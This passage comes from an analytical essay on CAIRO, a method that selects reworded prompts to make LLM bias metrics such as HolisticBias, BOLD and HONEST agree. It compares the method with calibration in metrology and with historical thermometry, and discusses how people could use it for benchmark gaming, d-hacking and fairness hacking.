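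Rewording prompts can also narrow what a metric measures, and this is harder to notice than dropping them. HolisticBias's religion prompts include "I love being Jewish", which is about a person, while BOLD's include "Some branches of Messianic Judaism believe that", which is about doctrine. If a language model reworded the first as "I love Judaism", the prompt would be about a religion instead of a person. The new wording might well agree better with BOLD, which would make CAIRO more likely to keep it, but HolisticBias would then measure less of how models respond to Jewish people.

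Small changes like these can alter what a metric measures. Clark and Watson report that psychologists trying to measure traits such as hardiness or pessimism have repeatedly written questions that largely measure neuroticism, which they blame partly on wording. Similarly, if rewording made the prompts of two bias metrics gloomier, both metrics could end up measuring how a model responds to gloomy text.

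### When a disagreeing prompt should go

Some prompts disagree with the rest because they are bad. A paraphrase may have lost the name of the group, or a sentence may have nothing to do with bias. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts a question as bad if, among other faults, it tests something other than the intended construct, such as a quirk of format. Keeping such prompts for breadth would only make the metric worse.

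Suppose now that B and C in the three-part example are not parts of bias, but irrelevant differences in how models respond to long sentences and to slang, so the target is A alone. Dropping the B and C prompts raises each metric's correlation with the target from 0.71 to 1.0, so the researcher was right to drop them. But the correlation between the metrics is the same as when B and C were parts of bias, 0.5 with all the prompts and 1.0 with only the A prompts. The researcher therefore can't tell from these correlations whether the dropped prompts were faulty or measured a real part of bias. That depends on what the researcher means by bias and on what the prompts say.

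Other researchers therefore use statistics to find suspicious questions and let people decide which are flawed. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for questions whose results correlated poorly or negatively with the rest of a benchmark, and had experts inspect them. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws. Removing flawed questions can change how models rank. They cite an earlier revision of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. But even at the method's best, about one in six flagged questions had no evident flaw, and dropping every flagged question would have removed those too.

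The share of false alarms could be higher for bias. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so sound questions should not correlate negatively with each other. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that sound questions can correlate negatively when a benchmark measures several things. An expert can also check a mathematics question against its correct answer, but a prompt that asks a model to continue a sentence about an actress has no correct answer.

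Reviewers can nevertheless check from the text whether a prompt still mentions the intended group, whether a rewording has kept its meaning, and whether the sentence belongs to the stated kind of bias. They should do this without knowing which prompts lower the agreement, because it is easy to find fault with a sentence already under suspicion. Clark and Watson advise against simply eliminating an item that is central to the construct but correlates poorly with it. The poor correlation may be due to a problem with the wording, the theory or the sample, or to having too few items of that kind.

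Another clue is whether the disagreeing prompts agree with one another. In the example, metric 1's B prompts all rank the models identically. That ranking is unrelated to A, but random noise would not make the prompts agree on it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends item factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such clusters. Ten models are far too few for this method, since Clark and Watson recommend at least 300 respondents when developing a questionnaire. With a small panel, researchers could instead check whether two halves of the suspect prompts rank the models similarly.

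A cluster can also come from a shared fault. *Testing and Validating Green Dental Laboratory 'Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice' (KAP) Scale*, a 2026 study of environmental attitudes among dental technicians, had four negatively worded questions that correlated with the rest at only 0.11 to 0.44, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 for the others. The four formed their own cluster. The researchers attributed this to the negative wording and removed the questions. But these were also the questions about the cost and inconvenience of green practices, so the scale lost that topic. The researchers suggest measuring these barriers separately in future versions.

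Bias researchers could do the same with sound prompts that disagree. If HolisticBias's prompts about non-binary people rank the models differently from its other gender prompts, a separate score for them would show a difference that forced agreement or a single average would hide.

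## What calibration requires

A researcher who selects prompts so that two bias metrics agree might say that she is calibrating them. In the science of measurement, calibration means something narrower. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, or JCGM (2012), defines it in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* as an operation with two steps. Someone first compares an instrument's readings with values that a measurement standard supplies, noting the uncertainty in both. They then use the comparison to work out how to turn later readings into results. (This is the third edition's definition. The fourth edition was still a draft in January 2026, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026).)

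Suppose a thermometer reads 2 in a bath that a reference standard measures at 0°C, and 97 in a bath at 100°C. If the scale is evenly spaced between those points, 95 divisions cover 100 degrees, so the temperature is (reading − 2) × 100/95, and a reading of 21 means 20°C. Calibration produces this rule for interpreting readings and leaves the thermometer unchanged.

Nobody knows how biased any of the ten models is, so CAIRO has nothing that corresponds to the two baths and only compares the metrics' readings with each other. JCGM does count a comparison between two standards as calibration if it is used to check or correct the value of one of them, but neither HolisticBias nor BOLD is a standard, and CAIRO changes both.

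CAIRO raised the correlation between HolisticBias and BOLD on religion from 0.18 to 0.98 and replaced three of the five models ranked most biased. A straight-line rule like the one for the thermometer could not have done either, because it never changes which of two readings is higher and it leaves Pearson's r unchanged.

Some kinds of calibration involve selection. For example, chemists can estimate the sugar in fruit from the light it reflects. They choose which wavelengths to use, and how much weight to give each, by testing them on fruit whose sugar content a laboratory has measured. Selecting prompts could be calibration in this sense if there were models whose bias someone had measured in another way.

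### What the steps of CAIRO resemble

Four other operations can make two instruments agree better or make their results easier to compare, and none of them needs a standard:

| Operation | What it does | Closest step in CAIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonising the scoring | Applies one scoring rule to both tests | Rating every continuation for toxicity |
| Averaging repeated readings | Reduces random error | Averaging over several rewordings |
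| Equating | Finds which score on one test corresponds to which score on another | None |
| Mutual adjustment | Changes two instruments until they match | Searching for the best pair of prompt subsets |

Scoring fairness metrics the same way removes one source of disagreement, but it can change what a test measures. For example, HONEST originally counted hurtful words, but Zayed and colleagues rescored its prompts for toxicity.

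Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the readings share. Five readings from a thermometer that reads 2 degrees too high will average 2 degrees too high. Rewording a prompt is also more like switching to a slightly different thermometer than taking another reading with the same one, because each wording may have its own error.

Examiners equate two versions of an exam when one is harder, so that 60 on the hard version might count the same as 65 on the easy one. *Why be concerned about how an instrument is calibrated?* introduces the problem with two thermometers that are identical except for their glass, both marked 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam. If their readings differ between those points, a conversion table makes them interchangeable without showing which is right. CAIRO provides no such table, so even after selection, a reader can't convert a model's gap on HolisticBias into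 the corresponding gap on BOLD. Equating also assumes that the two tests measure the same thing, which is in doubt here.

Searching for prompts that make the metrics agree is closest to mutual adjustment. If one clock shows 10:00 and another 10:10, setting both to 10:05 makes them agree but doesn't help you find out the time. JCGM describes adjustment as making an instrument give prescribed readings for given values of a quantity. That requires someone to already know the values, so mutual adjustment without them isn't adjustment in the technical sense. JCGM also treats calibration as a prerequisite for adjustment and notes that an instrument usually needs recalibrating afterwards.

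### Regnault's thermometers

One objection is that standards have to come from somewhere. The first people to measure temperature had no standard thermometer to consult. They could use mercury only by assuming that it expands evenly as it gets hotter, and they couldn't test that assumption without already knowing the temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

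The choice of liquid made a large difference, as figures from Chang's book in lecture notes from NYU show. All three thermometers read 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between thermometers without assuming that any of them was right. He tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied a detail that shouldn't matter. Chang calls this agreement comparability. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), an article on Chang's account, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while changing the density of the air inside an air thermometer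 shifted its readings by at most about 0.3°C. Regnault preferred air thermometers, and physicists later adopted gas thermometers as their standard.

Regnault seems to have chosen well. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined a temperature scale from thermodynamics, and *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that experiments by Joule and Thomson found Regnault's air thermometers in practical agreement with it. So physicists rejected instruments for disagreeing, without a standard to justify doing so, and ended up with better measurements. A defender of CAIRO could reasonably ask why bias researchers shouldn't do the same.

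Regnault compared thermometers of a single type. The equivalent test would compare HolisticBias and BOLD each with reworded versions of itself, and a metric that failed would be rejected as a whole. BOLD's religion test would probably fail, since its scores changed substantially when Mistral paraphrased the prompts. CAIRO instead keeps the rewordings of each benchmark that best match the other. Regnault would have done something similar if he had made 15 mercury and 15 alcohol thermometers from different kinds of glass, picked the five of each whose averages agreed best, and concluded that mercury and alcohol agree.

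Zayed and colleagues already have the data for Regnault's test, because they scored all ten models on every rewording. They could report how much each model's score changes from one rewording to the next, without using a second metric.

Regnault also needed much closer agreement than a correlation requires. In the table above, the mercury and water thermometers correlate at 0.96 and put the five temperatures in the same order, yet they differ by up to 24 degrees. By the standard that CAIRO uses, they would count as agreeing very well. A correlation is more informative when the instruments share two fixed points, as these do. Bias metrics share only one, since a model that gave the same reply to every prompt would have a gap of zero on any of them. No model provides a second fixed point, as boiling water does for thermometers.

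The French physicist Claude Pouillet's work is a closer parallel to CAIRO because he compared different types of instrument. In 1837 he measured very low temperatures with an air thermometer and a thermocouple, which uses the electric current between two metals. According to further notes from NYU, the thermocouple put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that. Chang calls the result "quite an impressive consistent ring of measurement methods". It was impressive because gas expansion and a current between metals are different physical effects, unlikely to share an error. By contrast, HolisticBias and BOLD, as CAIRO uses them, share a toxicity classifier and three rewording models.

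Even Regnault's result was provisional. According to Mapping Ignorance, he showed that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals but did not prove them correct, and Chang doesn't present him as having escaped circularity. A thermometer can be consistent and still be wrong. Evidence that air thermometers were more than consistent came later, when they agreed with a scale that did not depend on how they were built. A bias metric would need a similar outside check, or reference criterion.

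### Human judgement

People could read what the models write and judge whether it is biased. The toxicity gap is already distantly connected to human judgement, since toxicity classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled. But those labels usually describe single texts, not differences between groups. JCGM calls a result traceable only if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, each adding to the uncertainty. No such chain connects the labels to a model's bias score.

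In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with human judgement for misgendering (referring to someone as a gender they are not). They tested six models, the largest with at least 70 billion parameters, on three datasets. The pronouns were "he", "she", "they" and the neopronoun "xe", a newer alternative to the traditional pronouns. One common method checks which pronoun the model gives the highest probability in a fixed sentence. Another lets the model write freely and checks whether the first pronoun it uses is correct. The researchers converted each dataset so that they could apply both methods to the same material.

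The two methods gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases, and in 24.2% of cases with "xe". These rates understate the disagreement, because models get most cases right and the methods can agree by chance. Two unrelated methods that each marked 90% of cases correct would agree on 82% of them. After allowing for chance agreement, the correlation between the methods ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 on the MISGENDERED dataset and from 0.40 to 0.76 on the TANGO dataset. But TANGO's fixed sentences were built from the models' own free continuations, so both methods were examining much the same text.

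Two of the researchers then annotated 2,400 continuations from the other two datasets. They both read 200 of these and agreed about the pronouns 96% of the time. For many of the models, the automatic check of free text agreed with the human annotations less often than the two researchers agreed with each other. It missed errors after the first pronoun, and it could count a pronoun that referred to somebody else as misgendering. It also didn't detect when models avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name, or when models given he/him/his as Elizabeth's pronouns still wrote that "Elizabeth is a girl".

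Human judgement therefore looks like a usable reference for a narrow question, such as whether a pronoun refers to the right person and is the one that person uses. The 96% agreement is less reassuring for broader questions, because both annotators were authors working from the same definition and could share a mistake, just as two metrics can. Subramonian and colleagues say that whether an unrequested word like "girl" amounts to misgendering depends on the context and the person.

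### Realistic use

Researchers can check whether a metric predicts bias in tasks that people actually give to models, instead of judging the replies to artificial prompts. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) did this for gender and occupation. Its standard test gave a model an opening such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, descriptions of imaginary product users, and short texts for people learning English. The researchers used the same 40 occupations throughout, generated each text at least 30 times, and classified it as male or female by the majority of its pronouns.

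They then calculated three bias scores for every task. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between men and women, skew is the overall lean towards men, and stereotype is the tendency to give people the gender that is more common in their occupation. The rank correlations between the standard test and each realistic task were:

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
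| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User descriptions | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Texts for language learners | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Also, in all nine comparisons, different models ranked as least biased on the standard test and on the corresponding realistic task.

This is weaker evidence against the standard test than it may seem. The necessary probabilities aren't available for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so the comparison covers only seven of the nine models: three sizes of Llama-2 and four of Flan-PaLM. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship. Picking the wrong model all nine times isn't surprising either, because random choice would do that about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent. Lum and colleagues cautiously conclude that there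 is not yet evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as stand-ins for bias in real use.

Results on the realistic tasks were barely correlated with one another either. Across all nine models, the average rank correlations were 0.04 between stories and user descriptions, 0.06 between stories and learners' texts, and 0.18 between user descriptions and learners' texts. With at least 1,200 texts per model and task, random variation in what the models wrote is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. A metric that tracked gender bias in bedtime stories might therefore be useless for user descriptions. JCGM similarly defines validation as checking that an instrument is adequate for an intended use, so a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water needs separate validation before a laboratory uses it on human blood serum.

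One of the study's robustness checks resembles Regnault's test. The researchers reworded the standard test ten ways and each realistic task ten ways, and ran the three Llama-2 models on all of them. Scores varied significantly more between wordings of the standard test than between wordings of a single realistic task. By Regnault's criterion, the realistic tasks are the better instruments. But they still only approximate real use. The researchers did not validate them for realism or measure whether the texts had any effect on readers.

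### Decisions about people

*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) used a more concrete criterion: who gets selected when places are limited. Ten models with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters rated candidates for four jobs, using invented résumés whose names suggested a gender and one of four ethnic groups. The models also graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries. The researchers simulated many rounds of selection in which the highest-scoring candidates won.

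They measured the gap between groups in two ways. The demographic parity gap is the difference in the share of each group's candidates that win a place. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among qualified candidates only. They then correlated four bias metrics, all calculated from the models' ratings, with these gaps:

| Bias metric | Résumés, demographic parity | Résumés, equal opportunity | Essays, demographic parity | Essays, equal opportunity |
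|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The second and third metrics measure how far apart two groups' full score distributions are. The last metric pairs every candidate in the first group with every candidate in the second. It equals the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher minus the share in which the second group's candidate does.

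The difference in average score, probably the most familiar of the four metrics, was useless for résumés. For example, if one group's candidates score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all four in another group score 0.7, both groups average 0.7, but an employer with three places would give them all to the first group. The rank-biserial correlation is 0.5, which reflects that advantage. The résumé scores contained extreme low values like the 0.1, and Cyberey and colleagues suggest that such uneven distributions explain why the usual metrics did worse on résumés than on essays.

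The rank-biserial correlation had a built-in advantage, however, because it depends only on the order of the candidates, as does the selection it is supposed to predict. Even so, it can miss an unequal selection. If the first group scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and everyone in the second scored 0.5, the correlation would be zero, but if there were two places, both would go to the first group. More importantly for CAIRO, the bias metrics and the selections came from the same ratings. The study therefore shows which summary of a model's ratings best predicts its selections, but not whether a model's replies to BOLD or HolisticBias predict how it would treat job applicants. Nobody appears to have tested that for CAIRO's selected prompts.

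### Can a contested criterion serve as a standard?

Each of these criteria depends on a view of fairness that people could reject. For essays, Jensen–Shannon divergence correlates at 0.79 with the demographic parity gap and at −0.19 with the equal opportunity gap, so whether it is a good metric depends on which gap one considers unfair.

Often no selection can close both gaps, and measurement can't settle which selection is fairer. Suppose two groups have ten candidates each, with six qualified in the first group and three in the second, and an employer fills six places with qualified people. If she takes three from each group, the demographic parity gap is zero, but she has selected half of the qualified candidates in the first group and all of them in the second. If she takes four from the first and two from the second, she selects two thirds of the qualified candidates in both groups,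 but 40% of the first group gets a place and only 20% of the second.

Temperature had no comparable problem. Physicists disagreed about how to measure it, but their disagreement was not about justice. This difference is a good reason to doubt that researchers will ever find a single standard that does for bias what Thomson's scale did for temperature.

Agreement between metrics is not a good substitute for deciding what counts as bias. Zayed and colleagues also had to make that decision, since they scored every continuation for toxicity and ignored which group the model treated worse. After the search, the metrics measure whatever the selected prompts have in common, which may not match anyone's view of fairness.

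Calibration also doesn't require a standard that everyone accepts as the truth. JCGM allows the reference to be a measurement procedure, and its vocabulary includes quantities that exist only by convention. Rockwell hardness, for example, is defined by a set procedure for testing a material. It can rank materials, but the differences between values have no physical meaning. Bias researchers could similarly adopt a reference, such as the demographic parity gap in a specified hiring task, and report how well a metric predicts it. That reference would specify a definition of fairness, which a correlation of 0.98 between HolisticBias and BOLD does not. People who prefer equal opportunity could dispute the definition and test the same metric against their own criterion.

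## What would make the selection benchmark gaming

Selecting prompts isn't necessarily gaming just because it falls short of calibration. Gaming a benchmark means improving a reported number without improving what it's meant to measure. If one student raises her chemistry mark from 60 to 90 by studying, and another does so by getting the exam questions in advance, only the first student's mark still shows how much chemistry she knows.

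Whether selecting prompts for a high correlation is benchmark gaming depends on what a researcher uses the result to show. If she reports 0.90 as the highest correlation that CAIRO found between HolisticBias and HONEST, she is correct. If she uses it as evidence that the two metrics measure gender bias, it matters whether the search improved the metrics or only the correlation.

A misleading number counts as gaming only if someone chose something, such as a prompt or a dataset, because it improved the number. A researcher who calculates a single correlation between two poor metrics may get 0.90 by luck, but that isn't gaming, because she did nothing to raise it.

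### The bias score and the agreement figure

Someone could game either a model's bias score or the agreement figure. The bias score is meant to measure how biased the model is, and the model's developer wants it to be low. The agreement figure is the correlation between a pair of metrics. The people who design or use the metrics want it to be high, because a high correlation makes the metrics look trustworthy.

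CAIRO's search selects prompts to raise the agreement between fairness metrics. This also changes the bias scores, and most of the models ranked worst for religion bias were different after the search, but the selection rule ignores which models rise or fall. The bias scores are at risk of being gamed only if someone also chooses among the rankings the search produces.

The four-model example used earlier to explain the search shows how easy that would be. Two of its pairs of prompt subsets have almost the same correlation:

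| Rewordings added | Metric | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b and c | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.93 |
| | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | |
| a and d | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.92 |
| | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | |

The developer of model B can use rewordings b and c and truthfully claim that model B is the least biased on two metrics that correlate above 0.9. The developer of model A can make the same truthful claim about model A by using rewordings a and d.

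A search through nine million pairs probably produces many more near-ties. If 20 pairs were nearly tied and each put one of ten models first at random, a developer would have an 88% chance of finding a pair that put her own model first. Real pairs share prompts and would often produce the same winner, so the true chance is lower, but nobody has published the rankings needed to calculate it.

### D-hacking and fairness hacking

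In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn that companies can game a bias score by comparing many models and keeping the one that looks least discriminatory on a particular sample. The "d" stands for discrimination, and the name imitates p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

To demonstrate the problem, they trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to shrink the gap between men and women in how often the model makes a positive prediction. They did this for ten random splits of the data into a training part and a test part. The table shows each type's average gap and its gap on the split that was kindest to logistic regression:

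| Model type | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one chosen split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

On average, logistic regression is the least fair type by a factor of about two, but it is the fairest on the chosen split. A company that reported only that split could present its least fair model as its fairest. On a second dataset, of German credit applicants, the average gaps for the four types were close (8.1% to 9.2%), so picking the wrong type would have mattered little. But the best split for logistic regression showed a gap of 0.8%, less than a tenth of its average. Ten splits were enough to produce both results.

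Meding and Hagendorff (2023) describe two further methods in *Fairness Hacking*. One, intra-metric fairness hacking, keeps the same metric but changes which attributes of people, such as age or race, go into the analysis. They simulated 100 people with 1,000 random attributes and an algorithm with no built-in bias. By chance, the algorithm seemed to treat some groups worse than others, so anyone looking for discrimination could find an apparent example.

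Correcting for multiple tests can also hide a gap. In real data on the use of medical care, Meding and Hagendorff found a gap of 12.1 percentage points between racial groups on equal opportunity, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8 points. When they corrected for testing all 134 attributes in the data, the interval widened to include zero. The correction is proper if someone is searching through all 134 attributes. But a company that only wanted to hide a racial gap could test 133 irrelevant attributes as well, correct for all 134 tests, and report that the gap isn't significant.

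Inter-metric fairness hacking keeps the same attribute but changes the metric. On the same medical data, four of twelve fairness metrics indicated a bias against white people and the other eight a bias against Black people, so someone who reported a single metric could support either conclusion. No statistical correction solves this, because the metrics define fairness differently and each may be correct by its own definition.

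CAIRO could defend against this last practice, but only if every developer had to use the same selected prompts. If all metrics agreed, a developer would gain nothing by picking one. But the search that makes them agree allows a new choice between prompt subsets, which far outnumber the metrics. CAIRO's procedure doesn't ensure that developers use the same prompts, since it makes a new selection for each pair of metrics and each model panel.

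### Is intent necessary?

The two papers differ on whether hacking has to be intentional. Meding and Hagendorff's subtitle calls fairness hacking a "malicious practice", while Black and colleagues say that d-hacking can happen "inadvertently or deliberately". In one of their examples, a company could choose a random forest in good faith because it had the smallest gap of the four model types, 1.0%, when they trained and tested it in one Boston county. In a more rural area nearby, its gap was 5.9%, while a support vector machine's was only 2.7%.

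Meding and Hagendorff don't strictly require intent either. Their leading example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have medium or high scores. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a program generally can't meet both standards. Meding and Hagendorff call this arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but can't say that either side did it intentionally.

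American discrimination law, as Black and colleagues describe it, distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking policies that create unjustified disparities regardless of intent. A similar distinction makes sense for benchmarks. An inflated correlation misleads readers equally whether the researcher produced it carelessly or deliberately, so its effect is what matters in judging the number, though intent matters a great deal in judging the researcher.

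The kind of intent also matters. Everyone who runs CAIRO intends to raise the correlation between fairness metrics, since that is the method's purpose. Running the search is therefore not evidence that someone intends to make readers believe the metrics are better than they are.

An effect test counts a lot of honest overfitting as gaming, and some people will prefer to keep the word for deliberate cheating. They would then need another word for a number that honest selection has made misleading, and readers should discount that number as much as if it came from cheating.

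### One search in three hands

Suppose that three parties run the same search on HolisticBias and HONEST, and all of them get a correlation of 0.90.

The first party is a group of researchers who publish every step and the code. They deceive nobody, because readers can see that 0.90 is the best of millions of results and can check it against shuffled models. But publishing the steps doesn't make 0.90 stronger evidence about the metrics. If the abstract presents the number as a sign of reliability, the claim is still too strong, and many people read only the abstract. Whether this case counts as gaming therefore depends on what the researchers claim about the result, not on the search.

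It is gaming by any definition if a vendor finds several subsets that correlate at about 0.90 and uses the one that makes its own model look least biased. If the subsets are equally good, agreement gives the vendor no reason to prefer that one, and its model's rank is the only reason left. The vendor can't defend the choice by saying it had to use some subset, because it could have averaged the tied results. In the four-model example, averaging puts models A and B level on metric 1 and B ahead on metric 2, so the developer of model A would lose her claim to first place. A useful test is whether the vendor would have made the same choice with the models' names hidden. Full disclosure would let readers see how the vendor chose the subset, but the vendor would still have picked the bias score for its own benefit.

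An auditor with no model to promote can game the agreement figure without gaming the bias scores. She does this if she reports that the two metrics correlate at 0.90 across ten models but doesn't disclose that she searched for prompts that made them agree. Her readers will assume she computed only one correlation, and they have no way to find out otherwise.

Suppose the auditor's selected prompts really are better, and a test on new models would have given 0.88. Her number would then be about right, and by the definition used here she wouldn't have gamed it. It would still be wrong to hide the search, because she would be misreporting her evidence when neither she nor her readers had any way of knowing that the number would hold up.

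### Audits required by law

Legal requirements give companies more reason to behave like the vendor. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The law sets no pass mark, but a bad published result could help someone sue the employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers, though the law may not have applied to many of the others. In a companion study, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

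Employers publish some bad results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 published audits, and in 53% of them at least one group's selection rate was below four fifths of the comparison group's, a common warning sign of discrimination. But they also found audits that used applicant scores from a random number generator, and they list d-hacking among the risks.

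*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the law was still in force in August 2026, although a state audit in December 2025 had found that the city had no effective system for enforcing it. From October 2027, a Connecticut law will let courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination claims. The New York audits compare how often a tool selects people from each group and don't involve prompt-based metrics, so CAIRO has no role in them. But where a favourable test result can help in court, a company gains from choosing the test, and a high agreement figure could make that choice look neutral.

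### Is CAIRO itself gaming?

The argument that it is has three premises:

1. Zayed and colleagues offer agreement between metrics as evidence that the metrics measure bias.
2. CAIRO chooses prompts because they increase that agreement.
3. Choosing prompts in this way does not make the metrics better measures of bias.

Zayed and colleagues offer agreement between fairness metrics as evidence of the metrics' quality, though they hedge this in places. They describe correlation as a "proxy to validate" how accurately each metric captures bias, and they conclude that CAIRO allows "a more reliable fairness assessment". They could dispute this reading, since they stress that CAIRO isn't a new metric, only a way to increase the correlation between existing ones. Reporting that increase wouldn't be gaming if they claimed nothing more, but the quoted statements are also claims about how good the metrics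 are.

Nobody could dispute that CAIRO chooses prompts for their agreement, because that is the selection rule.

The main doubt is whether the selection improves the metrics. Zayed and colleagues believe it uncovers a pattern that the metrics share but that appears only with particular combinations of prompts. Selection could help if, for example, some rewordings had lost the name of the group and the search dropped them. But faulty rewordings can't explain why the metrics disagreed in the first place, since the correlation was only 0.30 with the original prompts. For the rise to 0.90 to be a real improvement, the chosen rewordings would have to measure bias much better than the sentences they paraphrase. That is possible, because the original wording may be poor or the 0.30 may be unluckily low. But Zayed and colleagues have no independent evidence for it, and chance can account for at least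 some of the rise.

A better defence of CAIRO rests on its other aim, which was to make studies of bias reduction comparable. For that purpose, agreement between metrics is itself the goal, so a method that increases it is a real improvement. But a technique for reducing bias produces an altered model, which wasn't among the ten that CAIRO used to choose the prompts. A developer needs the metrics to agree on models like hers, and the reported 0.90 may overstate how well they do.

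Several facts also count in the researchers' favour. They released their code, stated that they tried every combination of a given size, reported comparisons in which the method failed, and acknowledged that others could use the search for worse ends. They favour no model and had no obvious reason to, since they work at the research institute Mila, Polytechnique Montréal and IBM Research, none of which developed any of the ten models. This is good evidence against an intent to mislead, and it clears them of what the vendor and the auditor did. It doesn't show that they interpret the 0.90 correctly. Researchers with no stake in any model still benefit if their method works, and Meding and Hagendorff note that scientific publishing mostly rewards positive results.

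So it would be unfair to accuse Zayed and colleagues of cheating. But "gaming" probably does describe the effect when someone uses the two headline correlations as evidence that the metrics are valid, though a good result on new models and against an independent standard would show otherwise. The risk grows when other people repeat the numbers. A developer who cited the 0.98 to justify testing her model on BOLD, without mentioning how CAIRO produced it, would leave her readers as badly informed as the auditor's readers.

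## Conditions under which prompt selection can be defended

A researcher could defend selecting prompts for agreement by meeting seven conditions, though some claims need only one or two of them. Each condition guards against a particular way the result could mislead.

### Before the search

The first condition is to fix the construct and the groups in advance. Otherwise, a researcher who notices that two metrics agree better without non-binary people could drop them and still report agreement about "gender bias". Running only one search doesn't protect her. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) explains that a p-value can be invalid even for a single test if the analyst chose the test after seeing the data. To show that she met the condition, she can publish a dated plan that lists the groups, the scoring rule, the number of rewordings per subset and the statistic. For HolisticBias and HONEST, the plan would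 also have to specify whether HolisticBias's "binary" group corresponds to HONEST's "female" and "male" combined.

The second condition is to exclude prompts only for their content or quality, never for their effect on agreement. This keeps sound prompts that measure something only one of the metrics covers. Reviewers can apply a written list of faults, such as a missing group name, without seeing any scores. For gender, 15 rewordings of HolisticBias come to about 765,000 sentences, far too many to read. But if reviewers read 300 random sentences from one version and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its sentences are faulty. Doing this for all 15 versions means reading 4,500 sentences, about as many as Chataigner and colleagues' annotators read.

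This condition rules out CAIRO's reason for dropping prompt versions. A researcher could still search among versions that have all passed the review. But if those versions are really interchangeable, they should rank the models similarly, and the search should gain little. A large gain would suggest that the versions still measure different things or that the gain came from chance differences between them.

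The third condition is a minimum number of prompts for each group and each kind of content. Without it, the metrics could agree merely because they measure a small part of bias. If the minimum were 200 prompts per group, BOLD's religion test would fail even before any prompts were selected, since it has about 90 per group.

The researcher could also plant a known bias to check whether a metric still responds to bias against each group, which counting prompts doesn't show. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) used a similar check in an audit of stereotypes in ten models and eight languages. The audit scored each model from 0 to 1 by how strongly it preferred stereotyped text, and Kumar artificially raised some of these preferences. The audit's statistical test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. For selected prompts, a researcher could replace 5% of a model's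 continuations about non-binary people with toxic ones and see whether the score rises as much as it does with the full set of prompts.

### Reporting the search

The fourth condition is to repeat the same search with the models' scores on one metric shuffled, and compare the original result with the shuffled ones. This guards against mistaking chance agreement for real agreement. The researcher should report the median of the shuffled results and the value that only 5% of them exceed. This check is cheap, so it makes sense to run it before paying for tests on new models.

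The fifth condition is that the researcher publishes all candidate subsets and the rankings they give, so readers can see whether she chose, from several nearly tied options, one that favours a particular model. For CAIRO's nine million pairs, a short appendix listing the 320 underlying scores would be enough if a subset's score is an average, because readers could compute every ranking from them. She could also report how often each model ranks as most biased among the pairs whose correlation is within, say, 0.05 of the best.

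### Testing the choice on new models

The sixth condition is a test on held-out models, which played no part in choosing the prompts. It prevents a researcher from presenting a correlation that fits only her own panel as a property of the metrics. Suppose that she can run 60 models from 18 families:

1. She assigns six families with 20 models to the search and 12 families with 40 models to the test. A base model and all versions fine-tuned from it stay on the same side.
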